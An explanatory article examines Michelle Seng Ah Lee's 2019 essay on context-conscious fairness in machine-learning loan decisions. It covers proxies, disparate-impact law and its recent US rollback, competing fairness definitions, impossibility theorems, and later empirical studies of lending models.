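# Michelle Seng Ah Lee on context-conscious fairness in machine learning decisions

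## The 2019 essay and the lending decision it examines

Context-conscious fairness is an approach to judging decisions that people make with machine learning, which finds patterns in past cases instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Michelle Seng Ah Lee proposed it in *Context-conscious fairness in using machine learning to make decisions* (2019), while a student at the University of Oxford. Researchers had by then produced many mathematical definitions of fairness and tended to present each one as a condition for every use. Lee argues that no single definition suits every decision, and that whoever picks a model should compare the trade-offs of the available models for the decision at hand. Lee's example throughout is a bank deciding who gets a loan.

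### A prize essay

Lee's seven-page essay began as an entry in a 2018 student contest run by ACM SIGAI, the artificial intelligence group of a large professional society for computer scientists. In the call for entries, *2018 ACM SIGAI Student Essay Contest on Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, Mattei (2018) asked what requirements, if any, AI systems should meet when making decisions that directly affect humans. Students could also write about machines that people might mistake for humans. Entries could run to 5,000 words, and the organisers wanted students' own informed opinions, with sources, not summaries of other people's. Seventeen judges looked for depth of insight, creativity, technical merit and novelty of argument. Lee's essay was one of three winning entries in the second 2019 issue of the group's newsletter, ACM SIGAI's *AI Matters* (2019), and the editors held other winners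 for the next issue.

Lee trained no model and ran no experiment for the essay. The evidence comes from other people's studies, and the two charts sketch what a bank might plot with its own numbers. According to a profile at the University of Cambridge, Lee studied social data science at the Oxford Internet Institute, in a digital ethics group under the philosopher Luciano Floridi, then began a Cambridge doctorate on bias in machine learning while working part-time in risk analytics at the consultancy Deloitte. The essay has the same practical focus and is written more for people who have to choose a model than for those who build one.

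### What the bank predicts, and from what

When someone applies for a loan, the bank has their application form and credit history, which show their income, existing debts and whether they paid past bills on time. A default-prediction model uses these facts to estimate the chance that the applicant will default, meaning fail to repay. The bank turns the estimate into a decision by choosing a cut-off. For example, if the cut-off is 10%, an applicant with a 6% chance of default gets the loan and one with a 14% chance does not. The bank may also use the estimate to set the interest rate. Lee expects a person to use the estimate in weighing each case, and does not want it to decide the outcome automatically.

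A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. For lenders in the United States, the main list comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA). The Act first covered sex and marital status, and in 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, among other things. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the regulations under the Act, recounts this history in its rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

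Lee thinks machine learning has made it useless to delete the protected attribute from the data, a safeguard computer scientists call "fairness through unawareness". The reason is proxies, which are inputs that carry information about a protected attribute without naming it. Neighbourhood is the classic example. In the practice known as redlining, American lenders rated areas where minorities lived as riskier, which kept African Americans from getting mortgages even where no form included a question about race.

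In machine learning, a combination of inputs can serve as a proxy for race. Postcode, occupation, school and shopping habits may together reveal a lot about an applicant's race, even if each reveals little alone. This can happen without anyone intending it. If race correlates with default in the old records, for whatever reason, training will favour any combination of inputs that tracks race, because it improves the predictions.

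The trouble with the concept of a proxy is that in an unequal society nearly everything about a person correlates with race to some degree. Lee declines to treat income as a simple proxy because, although it differs between racial groups, it also bears directly on whether someone can afford the repayments. That seems right, but it leaves a difficult case, which Lee also raises. A discriminatory employer can hold down a worker's pay, which reduces both the worker's chance of getting a loan and their ability to repay one. The bank may then predict repayment accurately and still pass on an injustice from the labour market.

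### The applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

A lending model learns from past loans, so it has repayment records only for applicants who were approved. Suppose a bank received 1,000 applications, approved 700, and saw 35 of those borrowers default. The bank knows that 5% of the approved group defaulted, but it knows almost nothing about whether the other 300 would have repaid. Some of them may have borrowed elsewhere, but those loans had different terms and are weak evidence at best. The bank could find out by lending to a random sample of people it would normally refuse, but it would have to pay for the defaults.

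The gap matters most for the people with the strongest grounds for complaint. If past loan officers turned away most Black applicants, the records contain few Black borrowers, and any estimate for a new Black applicant is based on little evidence. Lee concludes that the extent of the error is hard to determine. The gap also makes it hard to apply any definition of fairness that refers to people who *would have* repaid.

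Lee is less careful about the direction of the error. The essay suggests that historical discrimination inflates the estimated risk of minority borrowers. This can happen, for instance when lenders charged those borrowers more and so made them likelier to default. But a loan officer who held Black applicants to a stricter standard would have approved only the safest of them, and a model trained on those borrowers could make the group look safer than it is. Which effect is larger depends on how the old decisions were made, and we would need the missing outcomes to find out.

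Lee cites an analysis by Deku, Kara and Molyneux of British consumer credit data from 2001 to 2009, covering 58,642 households, which found that non-white households were less likely to have financing. This is a good reason to examine lenders more closely, but the finding, as Lee reports it, does not distinguish households that a lender refused from households that never applied.

### Worse than a biased person, and easier to check

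Lee considers a biased model more worrying than a prejudiced loan officer because the model repeats its bias consistently. Fifty loan officers who share a prejudice will act on it unevenly, so an applicant who fails with one may succeed with another. A model gives the same answer to the same inputs in every branch, so its bias in effect becomes the bank's policy, and applicants can no longer get a different result by chance. How much this matters depends on the market, because an applicant can still try a second bank if it uses a different model, but will get the same answer everywhere if every bank has bought the same one.

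Human judgement is not a safe alternative to a flawed model, and Lee observes that the realistic alternative may be a worse model. Lee cites a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan in which job applicants with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than applicants with Black-sounding names. Traditional credit scorecards, which long predate machine learning, are missing the same outcomes.

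A model applies any bias consistently across applications, which also makes the bias easier to detect. An auditor can run ten thousand old applications through a model, count the approvals in each group, then change one input and run them all again, which is impossible with a loan officer. Lee states that machine learning models are auditable for fairness but does not work through an audit. In practice, the auditor has to know which applicants belong to which group, and US lending rules limit the collection of some protected information, as the CFPB's overview page, *12 CFR Part 1002*, notes. Lenders therefore often have to guess applicants' race from their names and addresses to test whether their models also use such details as proxies for race.

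### Disparate impact without intent

A rule or practice has a disparate impact if it disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. British lawyers call this indirect discrimination. It matters to Lee's argument because a court would find no intent in a model that reconstructs race from harmless-looking inputs. Lee writes that discriminatory impact is illegal in both the UK and the US regardless of intent, unless the practice is crucial to a legitimate business requirement. Accurate prediction of default might be such a requirement. The essay bases its account of the law on two Supreme Court decisions, one from each country, which it cites through legal commentaries.

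The American case is *Texas Department of Housing & Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Texas non-profit complained that the state allocated tax credits for low-income housing in a way that concentrated it in Black neighbourhoods. The court held that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. It added that a statistical gap is not enough by itself, and the claimant must point to a policy that causes it.

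That Act covers the sale, rental and financing of homes, including mortgages, but not credit cards or ordinary car loans. The relevant federal statute for those is ECOA, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. From 1977, however, Regulation B, which implements ECOA, included an "effects test", which the Federal Reserve Board based on congressional reports from 1975 and 1976. The Senate report left courts and agencies free to consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. So even in 2019, Lee's statement was well supported for mortgages, but for most other loans it depended on a regulator's reading of what Congress had meant.

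The regulator has now reversed that reading. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". He directed all agencies to give such cases low priority, and the lending and housing regulators by name to review their open ones. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB deleted the effects test from Regulation B and added a statement that ECOA does not recognise it. It also removed its warning that neutral factors in a credit scoring system could be challenged under the test, which is very nearly the situation Lee describes. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that the change took effect on 21 July and that it is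 unclear whether courts will agree with the agency.

The CFPB argues mainly from the text of ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and the other attributes but lacks the wording about effects that the Supreme Court found in the housing and employment statutes. The agency also worried that lenders who fear liability will start taking race into account when they design their policies. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Critics answered that Congress had made its intention clear, and that the effects test matters more as lenders adopt complicated AI systems. Some supporters replied that ECOA still forbids lenders from deliberately using a proxy. That is true, but the prohibition doesn't cover Lee's case, because nobody chose the proxy.

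Other federal agencies have moved the same way. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) published a proposal on its disparate-impact rules under the Fair Housing Act. Lehman (2026), in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, explains that it would abolish the department's step-by-step test for such claims and leave courts to work out the standard. In tests of this kind, the claimant first shows the harm, and the defendant then shows a legitimate need. The claimant can still win by showing a less harmful way to meet that need, a step that Lee's summary of the law omits.

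The American half of Lee's legal premise has therefore weakened a great deal. The 2015 ruling still stands, and no agency can overturn the Supreme Court's reading of a statute, so a rejected mortgage applicant can still sue over a model's effects. For other kinds of credit, the federal regulator now says the law allows no such claim. Federal agencies are unlikely to bring such claims over any kind of credit, including mortgages. State law fills part of the gap. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026), written for a fair-housing group, reports that fourteen state attorneys general announced in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending. The executive order had already directed the US Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides such state rules.

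The CFPB's rule also faces challenges in court. The National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to stop it on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts theirs as the second such suit. If the rule survives, an American lender offering car loans or credit cards will have no federal duty to justify a model's unintended effects, and Lee's case for examining them will have to rest on ethics, state law or the lender's own interest in good predictions.

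The British premise is firmer because Parliament wrote it into a statute. Section 19 of the Equality Act 2010 defines indirect discrimination by the disadvantage a practice causes, and allows a defence if the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, which is a stricter standard than business convenience. The Act covers lenders because it applies to services as well as employment, although the case Lee cites, *Essop v Home Office* (2017), was about promotion in the civil service. Staff had to pass a skills test, and older and ethnic minority candidates passed at lower rates for reasons nobody could identify. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage, but not why. That is probably the most useful part of the ruling for a loan applicant assessed by a model that even the bank may not understand.

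## Checking whether a fairness definition suits the decision

Lee's procedure starts with the definitions of fairness, because each assumes something about why two groups of applicants fare differently. The simplest view is that the fairest model is the most accurate one. Lee reasons that if minority borrowers really are riskier, better predictions raise society's total welfare and give each applicant the loan and interest rate they deserve. Lee treats total welfare and what applicants deserve as one idea, though they are separate. Lee doubts that lending records are good enough to justify equating fairness with accuracy, and turns to three definitions that compare groups or individuals directly.

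To compare fairness definitions, suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 60 applicants would repay a loan, and in group B, 30 would. Let G stand for an applicant's group (most papers write this as A). Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and Ŷ = 1 means the bank approves the loan. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the share of group A that the bank approves.

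It is easy to confuse which outcome is coded as 1, the positive outcome. In a longer treatment of the subject, *Algorithmic Fairness in Mortgage Lending*, Lee and Floridi (2020) count default as the positive outcome and define equalised opportunity by the false negative rate. In their table, that rate is the share of defaulters whom the bank approved, but their written explanation is about applicants who would repay.

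### Demographic parity

Demographic parity holds when the bank approves the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Lee ties demographic parity to strict egalitarianism, the view that each racial group should get equal outcomes. Under this definition, a bank with money for 90 loans must make 45 to each group. Even with a model that predicted repayment perfectly, the bank would have to reject 15 people in group A who would repay and approve 15 in group B who would default. Approval may do those 15 people in group B little good, since defaulting would leave them with a debt they can't pay and a damaged credit record.

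Lee objects that a gap in approvals may have a legitimate cause, such as the difference in incomes between racial groups. Parity would then mean lending to minority applicants whose incomes are too low, which Lee calls reverse discrimination.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro had already made two other objections to parity. A bank can satisfy parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. If it picked its 45 borrowers from group B at random, it would expect only 13 or 14 of them to repay, yet the approval rates would still match. This can happen without malice when the bank has little data on one group. Parity also rules out a perfectly accurate model whenever the groups repay at different rates.

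Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to estimate how much profit a hypothetical lender would lose under parity. The lender profits when an applicant's chance of default is below 18%. A single cut-off for all races earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equalised opportunity earned 92.8% and parity earned 69.8%. Under the single cut-off, Black applicants who would not have defaulted found it much harder to qualify than others did, and under parity they found it easier. The exact percentages are only illustrative, because the researchers counted a default on any of a person's accounts, which is far more common than a default on one new loan.

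### Equalised opportunity

Equalised opportunity compares only the people who would repay:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B, Y = 1)

The perfect model meets this condition because it approves everyone who would repay, 60 people in group A and 30 in group B. An imperfect model that approves 90% of the repayers in group A (54 of 60) must also approve 90% of those in group B (27 of 30). Hardt and colleagues show that a lender can meet the condition with an existing score, without retraining anything, by setting a separate cut-off for each group. But that lender would be using race in the decision, and Lee and Floridi point out that ECOA does not allow this in the United States.

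Lee presents equalised opportunity as an application of the political philosopher John Rawls's ideas, but the essay wrongly says that his difference principle calls for equality of opportunity. These are separate requirements, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *John Rawls* explains. Fair equality of opportunity means that people with the same talents and the same willingness to use them have the same prospects in education and work, whether their parents were rich or poor. The difference principle concerns income and wealth, and allows inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. Rawls gave fair equality of opportunity priority over the difference principle.

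Neither requirement matches the formula for equalised opportunity. A bank that rejected everyone would satisfy the formula, because it would approve 0% of repayers in both groups, but it would do nothing for the worst-off. The formula also takes each applicant's ability to repay as given, whereas Rawls wanted to equalise the schooling and job prospects that shape it. He meant his principles for a society's main institutions, so they are hard to turn into a rule for one bank. His work could have supported Lee's argument in another way, because he rejected a single principle for every subject and held that the right principle for anything "depends on the nature of that thing".

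Lee objects that equalised opportunity takes recorded outcomes at face value and so cannot deal with discrimination already in the data. She draws on Ronald Dworkin, who argued that people should be worse off only through their own choices, not bad luck. Applicants can build a credit history, but they do not choose their race or upbringing, and Lee thinks these influences cannot be separated in the data. (The essay cites the first of Dworkin's two 1981 articles on equality, which is about welfare, but the theory Lee describes is in the second.) Rawls also considered race and class of birth morally arbitrary, so the two philosophers are closer on this point than Lee implies.

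### When the records are wrong

Suppose the bank's records wrongly list 15 people in group B as people who would not repay, perhaps because earlier lenders refused them and the bank treated a refusal as a sign of bad credit. A model that learns from these records still approves 60 people in group A and 30 in group B. By the bank's figures, it approves all 30 repayers in group B, or 100%, the same rate as in group A. But 45 people in group B would have repaid, so the true rate is 30 of 45, or 67%. An auditor with the same data would pass the model and have no way to notice the mistake.

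Parity would reveal a gap here but would not fix it. Suppose the bank raised its approvals in group B from 30 to 45 by choosing 15 at random from the 70 applicants it had rejected. It would then have the right number of borrowers, but it could expect only about three of the added 15 to be good borrowers and the rest to default. Better information about rejected applicants would help more than either formula.

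Lee's objection to parity holds to the extent that the recorded gap in risk is real, whereas the objection to equalised opportunity holds to the extent that the gap is false. In this version of the example, the gap is partly real, since the true numbers are 60 and 45 and the recorded ones are 60 and 30. The lender can't use either formula to work out how much of the gap is real, so it has to find out how its records came about. The answer may differ between mortgages and credit cards, or between two banks. This is the best argument in the essay for judging fairness in context, although Lee never compares the two objections.

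"Biased records" can also mean either data that measure the world badly or accurate data about an unjust world, a distinction drawn in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness*. The 15 missed borrowers are a case of bad measurement, while Lee's appeal to Dworkin is about injustice. Suppose the records are right, and only 30 people in group B would repay because employers underpay the rest. Better data would then change nothing, and the bank would face a moral question about how much it should pay to offset an injustice it did not commit. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, whose work the entry discusses, thinks that a lender has a moral reason not to compound an earlier injustice, but that other reasons can outweigh it.

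### Counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness deals with the cause of the gap directly. An applicant should get the same decision as they would have got had they belonged to another group. The definition comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, and with G again for the group it reads:

P(Ŷ(G←g, U) = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ(G←g′, U) = y | X = x, G = g)

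X stands for everything else the bank observes about the applicant, and U for background factors it does not observe. Ŷ(G←g′, U) is the decision after changing the applicant's group to g′ and keeping the background factors the same. The equality must hold for every possible decision y and every other group g′.

The essay has a capital Y on the left side of the formula, so that side gives the probability that the prediction matches the actual outcome. Lee and Floridi's later version has a different error. Its right-hand side refers to someone who actually belongs to the other group, so the formula compares two different people who share the same X. Any model that ignores race would pass, which reduces the formula to the "unawareness" that Lee rejects.

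To apply the definition, the bank needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each fact about an applicant comes about. Suppose that discrimination by employers takes £5,000 a year off the pay of everyone in group B, and that an applicant from group B earns £25,000. The bank uses the model to work out the applicant's background factors, then changes the group to A and recalculates the income as £30,000. If the bank lends only to people who earn more than £28,000, it would reject the applicant in group B but accept the same applicant in group A, so the rule is unfair to this applicant. A rule based on what the applicant would earn without discrimination would pass, because that figure is £30,000 in either group.

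The applicant still has only £25,000 a year from which to repay. Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence. They give a loan example in which a prejudiced employer lowers someone's chance of a job and so raises their risk of default, and conclude that even a perfect forecast of default would not be counterfactually fair. Approving 60 people in group A and 30 in group B can therefore satisfy equalised opportunity but violate counterfactual fairness, if group membership caused the difference.

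Lee objects on practical grounds that it is very hard to separate the effect of race on creditworthiness from the effects of education, job and neighbourhood, so any causal model of lending needs strong assumptions. Kusner and colleagues similarly say that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, and that in general even experiments could not rule out the wrong ones.

The researchers used a survey of 21,790 American law students to build two counterfactually fair models of first-year grades, each from different assumptions about how race, sex and unobserved factors affect test scores. The typical prediction errors were 0.929 and 0.918, against 0.873 for a model that used race and sex freely. The fair models were only slightly less accurate, but the researchers could not tell from the data whether either set of assumptions was true. To check the ordinary models for unfairness,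 they had to assume that one of their own causal models was correct.

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) also points out that, before any estimating begins, someone must decide which alternative worlds count. For example, the bank's data cannot show whether a Black applicant would have grown up in the same neighbourhood and gone to the same school if they had been white.

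Some details of Lee's account make the definition look weaker than it is. In the example of the discriminatory employer, race affects income and income affects repayment. This is an ordinary causal chain and exactly the case that Kusner and colleagues work through, but Lee calls it reverse causality, in which the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. Lee also restricts X to features that are not proxies. In the original, X covers all the remaining attributes, and much of what the definition can catch is influence through proxies. Kusner and colleagues take their method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and mention the philosopher David Lewis only in passing, though Lee traces the approach to Lewis.

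### Could one definition suit every decision?

Lee concludes that no single definition can prevent unfair treatment in every use. The lending example doesn't establish this, because it shows only that two definitions can mislead a lender and that a third is hard to apply. A fourth might work better, and a definition can be correct even where nobody has the data to apply it.

Lee accuses researchers of offering their definitions as "one-size-fits-all". This is unfair to Hardt and colleagues, who wrote that meeting or violating their condition does not prove a model fair or unfair, and that resolving such concerns requires substantial investigation of the particular domain. They also warned that the recorded outcomes might be unreliable or biased, which is Lee's main objection to their definition. They credit the argument that fairness depends on the task to an earlier paper by Dwork and colleagues,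 which Lee cites for a different point.

The charge is more accurate for Kusner and colleagues, who propose causal modelling as the general way to regulate fairness, though users must build a new causal model for each problem. It is most accurate for the auditing software that Lee and Floridi criticise, which gives pass or fail results on several definitions at a fixed threshold.

Hardt and colleagues also give a stronger argument for context than any in the essay. They imagine two situations. In one, the most accurate score combines an applicant's financial record with a stand-in for race, such as the language they speak at home. In the other, the most accurate score uses only income, which differs between races and directly determines the chance of repayment. Using the applicant's language looks like racial profiling, while using income seems much less objectionable. Yet Hardt and colleagues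 prove that race, repayment and the scores can have exactly the same statistical pattern in both situations. Any test that uses only those three things, as demographic parity and equalised opportunity do, must give the same result for both scores, so telling them apart requires knowing what the inputs mean.

The essay does not cite the impossibility theorems either, though they were three years old and support it better than its own objections do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied scores that estimate a person's chance of, for example, repaying a loan. They examined three conditions:

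- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 40%, 40% repay, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who would repay get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who would not repay get the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if perfect prediction is possible or the two groups repay at the same rate.

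The 200 applicants can illustrate the core of the proof. Let r be the average score of people who would repay and d the average score of people who would not. The balance conditions make r and d the same in both groups. Under calibration, the scores in each group must add up to the number of people in that group who repay. This gives 60r + 40d = 60 for group A and 30r + 70d = 30 for group B. The only solution is r = 1 and d = 0, which is a perfect forecast.

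Demographic parity is harder still to combine with the others, because even a perfect forecast fails it here. Calibration requires average scores of 60% and 30%, while parity requires the averages to be equal. Kleinberg and colleagues add that parity conflicts with the two balance conditions unless repayers and defaulters receive the same average score, which would make the score useless to a bank.

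The theorem shows that any lender using an imperfect score, whether an algorithm or a loan officer produced it, must give up at least one of the three conditions wherever repayment rates differ between groups. It does not show that the right choice varies from one decision to another, and Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend any of the conditions. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that calibration within groups is the only one of the statistical conditions that fairness requires. If he is right, a bank can satisfy calibration in every decision and ignore the other conditions, and the theorem does not support Lee's argument. In a reply reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lily Hu points out that people belong to many groups at once and that no imperfect score can be calibrated for all of them.

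One reason to choose a fairness definition according to the decision, as Lee proposes, is that the same error can have different consequences. If a court uses a risk score to decide whom to jail, wrongly labelling more Black defendants than white ones as dangerous seriously harms those Black defendants. If an agency uses the same score to decide who gets extra support, the same errors may benefit them. In lending, a wrongful refusal can prevent an applicant from getting a home, and a wrongful approval can leave them with a debt they cannot pay. Which error is worse depends on the size and terms of the loan.

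A defender of counterfactual fairness can still reply that one definition underlies the others. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) proves that, depending on the causal structure, counterfactual fairness can be equivalent to demographic parity, to calibration, or to equalised odds, which extends equalised opportunity to people who would default. On this view, context determines which statistic to check but doesn't change what fairness means. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) likewise warns that definitions at odds with the real causal relationships in the data can mislead. The disagreement makes little practical difference to a lender, because on either view it has to investigate its market before choosing a test.

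## Comparing models by their trade-offs and choosing the input data

Lee wants a bank to build several models, from simple to complex, and plot them on a chart rather than pick one definition of fairness. One axis shows the aggregate benefit, such as how many more people can borrow. The other shows the harm to protected groups, such as how many minority applicants lose a loan they would have got before. The decision-maker then chooses the model with the balance they prefer. This trade-off analysis shows which models are better or worse on each axis, but does not label any of them fair or unfair.

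Lee expects better predictions to help borrowers as a whole, because a lender that knows more about its applicants takes less risk and can lend to people it used to refuse. But the lender will also refuse some applicants who would have got a loan under the old method. Lee cites a study of American mortgages in which Fuster and colleagues found that these applicants came disproportionately from minority groups.

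The chart in the essay is a sketch without data, and its shape depends on two assumptions that Lee says a bank should test:

- More complex models bring more aggregate benefit.
- The extra benefit comes at the expense of the protected group.

Lee finds the first assumption reasonable wherever a bank is seriously considering machine learning. It would fail if the true relationship between the inputs and default were linear, which Lee thinks is rare, and it can also fail when a bank has too few records, because a complex model then learns noise in the data. Whether the second assumption holds depends on how the protected attribute and the outcome are related in the bank's own market. If it is false, the bank has no trade-off to make and can choose the model that does better on both axes.

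### Five models and an imaginary billion dollars

Lee and Floridi later drew such a chart from real applications. They used HMDA data, the records that American mortgage lenders publish under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, and sampled 50,000 approved and 50,000 refused applications from 2011. All came from Black or non-Hispanic white applicants. They trained five kinds of model to predict the lender's decision, leaving out race, sex and the minority share of the neighbourhood:

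- Logistic regression adds up the inputs, each multiplied by a weight.
- A decision tree sorts applicants with a series of yes-or-no questions.
- A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees.
- K-nearest neighbours copies the majority decision among the five most similar past applications.
- Naive Bayes treats each input as separate evidence, as if the inputs were unrelated.

They then imagined a single lender with $1 billion that funds the applicants most likely to repay until the money runs out. They measured harm as the share of Black applicants the model rejected. They measured the benefit, which they call financial inclusion, by multiplying the value of the loans by the model's accuracy.

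The random forest did better than naive Bayes on both measures. Its denial rate for Black applicants was 10.7 percentage points lower, and the expected value of its loans was $55.27 million higher. Choosing between the decision tree and logistic regression involved a trade-off, because the tree's loans were worth $15.6 million more but its denial rate for Black applicants was 3.8 percentage points higher.

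HMDA data do not record who defaulted, so Lee and Floridi assumed that every approved applicant repaid and every refused applicant would have defaulted. "Accuracy" in their chart therefore means agreement with lenders' decisions in 2011, including any that were prejudiced. They acknowledge that the data cannot support conclusions about discrimination and say they only want to demonstrate the method.

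The assumption also creates some of the conflict shown in the chart. In the sample, lenders approved 52% of white applicants and 29% of Black applicants. A model that copied these decisions perfectly would refuse 71% of Black applicants, while a coin toss would refuse about half. Improving accuracy from a coin toss to a perfect copy must therefore raise the refusal rate for Black applicants, whether or not they would have repaid.

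"Financial inclusion" is a misleading name for the other axis. The $55.27 million is a difference of 5.5 percentage points in accuracy, applied to a $1 billion budget. Lee and Floridi convert it into 368 extra loans of $150,000, the median size, but every model lends the same $1 billion, enough for about 6,700 such loans. The models differ in how much money the lender expects back. Even that estimate is rough, because it uses each model's accuracy across all applicants, while the lender funds only those who look safest. The figure does not measure whether anyone previously excluded would get a loan.

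### Does a more accurate model hurt protected groups?

In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues repeated the exercise with 2021 HMDA data. Most of them work at the National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights group. They kept the sampling method, the five kinds of model and the assumption that approval means repayment.

The random forest was the most accurate, agreeing with the lenders in just over 67% of cases, and without race as an input it had the highest expected loan value. But it refused more Black applicants than naive Bayes did, the reverse of the 2011 result. Adding race as an input tended to raise Black refusals slightly in 2011 but often lowered them in 2021, when naive Bayes with race refused the fewest Black applicants of all. A bank therefore cannot reuse a ranking from an old chart. This supports Lee's advice to compare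 models afresh for each decision, but it also makes one chart weak evidence about which kind of model is fairer.

The ranking also depends on how one measures harm. Samad and colleagues found that the random forest had a 24% gap between white and Black applicants on equalised opportunity, against 6% for logistic regression. When they compared how often positive predictions were right in each group, the gap was 3% for the random forest and 18% for logistic regression. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) compares four models on 446,902 New York applications from 2017. The random forest had the smallest difference in error size between racial groups, but the paper warns against reading this as evidence of fairness.

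Researchers need to know who repaid their loans to find out whether accuracy conflicts with fairness. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, matched HMDA records from 2018 to repayment records from Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages from lenders. They had data on 9,195 borrowers whose sex was recorded, and counted a loan as a default if payments ever fell at least 90 days behind.

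Fang and colleagues' ordinary logistic regression had an AUC of 0.724, meaning that if we pick one borrower who repaid and one who defaulted, the model gives the better score to the one who repaid 72.4% of the time. When they trained the model to approve men and women at equal rates, the AUC stayed at 0.724. When they equalised the error rates instead, it was 0.722.

Lee's second assumption fails here, but this was an easy case because about 93% of both the women and the men avoided default. The impossibility theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues predicts a conflict only when groups repay at different rates. Fang and colleagues did not test race, and their data cover only people who got a mortgage.

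They did find that, among borrowers the model would refuse, women tended to need larger changes to their finances to win approval, a disadvantage that does not show up in approval rates. The size of this difference was uncertain. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1, it averaged 0.125 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.093. Training the model to narrow the average gap cut it by about 60% with little loss of accuracy. A version that accounted for how one change affects another, such as income affecting the debt ratio, cut it by more than 90% but raised the lender's expected losses.

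*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* by Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) does find a conflict over race. They audited 79,251 personal loans that an American online lending platform made in 2019, using the platform's own inputs and each borrower's repayments. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The researchers' own model, built without race or sex, overestimated the risk of women. It underestimated the risk of Black borrowers, whereas Lee worried that models would overstate minority risk.

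Adding race and sex to the model corrected both errors. Coots and colleagues estimate that using the corrected predictions at this one lender would cut approvals of Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raise approvals of women by 1.5 points. Fair lending law forbids using such a model, and it would barely improve overall accuracy, since the AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667. The platform had to guess race from names and addresses, which may have made the differences look smaller than they are.

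On Lee's chart, the corrected model would look like a poor trade-off, with almost no aggregate benefit and more refusals of Black applicants. But Coots and colleagues have a fairness reason to want it, because women pay more than equally risky men under the existing model. Neither of Lee and Floridi's axes measures that difference, so the choice of axes can determine which model looks better.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

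A less discriminatory algorithm is a model that serves the lender as well as its current one but produces a smaller gap in approval rates between groups. A lender can look for one by trying different kinds of model, as Samad and colleagues recommend, or by training the same kind many times.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, took the second route, training thousands of models of each kind on different random portions of the same data. The approval gap often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. A lender could therefore often narrow the gap with little loss of accuracy by training many models and keeping the best. The main exception was random forests on HMDA data, where achieving the smallest gap lost about 5% in accuracy.

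Each kind of model is therefore better shown on Lee's chart as a cloud of points than as a single point. Lee and Floridi found a 10.7-point difference between random forest and naive Bayes, which is smaller than the spread Hays and colleagues often found within one kind of model. But Hays and colleagues drew samples of only 3,000 records and expect less variation with the much larger datasets that lenders use.

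Lenders have complained that such a search could go on forever. Hays and colleagues propose a stopping rule. The lender sets a threshold by weighing the value of a narrower gap against the cost of training another model. After each new model, their method calculates an upper limit on the average improvement that one more would bring, and the lender stops when that limit falls below the threshold. In their tests, after about 60 models, each additional one narrowed the gap by only hundredths of a percent. The lender could show the calculation to a court, but it covers only repeated training by the same procedure. Different inputs or better data might still narrow the gap further.

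Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out when a trade-off becomes unavoidable. In the earlier example, each group has 100 applicants, of whom 60 in group A and 30 in group B would repay. If the bank rates a model by the share of good borrowers it approves minus the share of bad borrowers it approves, a perfect model scores 1. The way to equalise that model's approval rates that lowers its score least is to approve 30 more people in group B, all of whom would default. Since 110 applicants across both groups would default, the score falls by 30/110, to 0.73.

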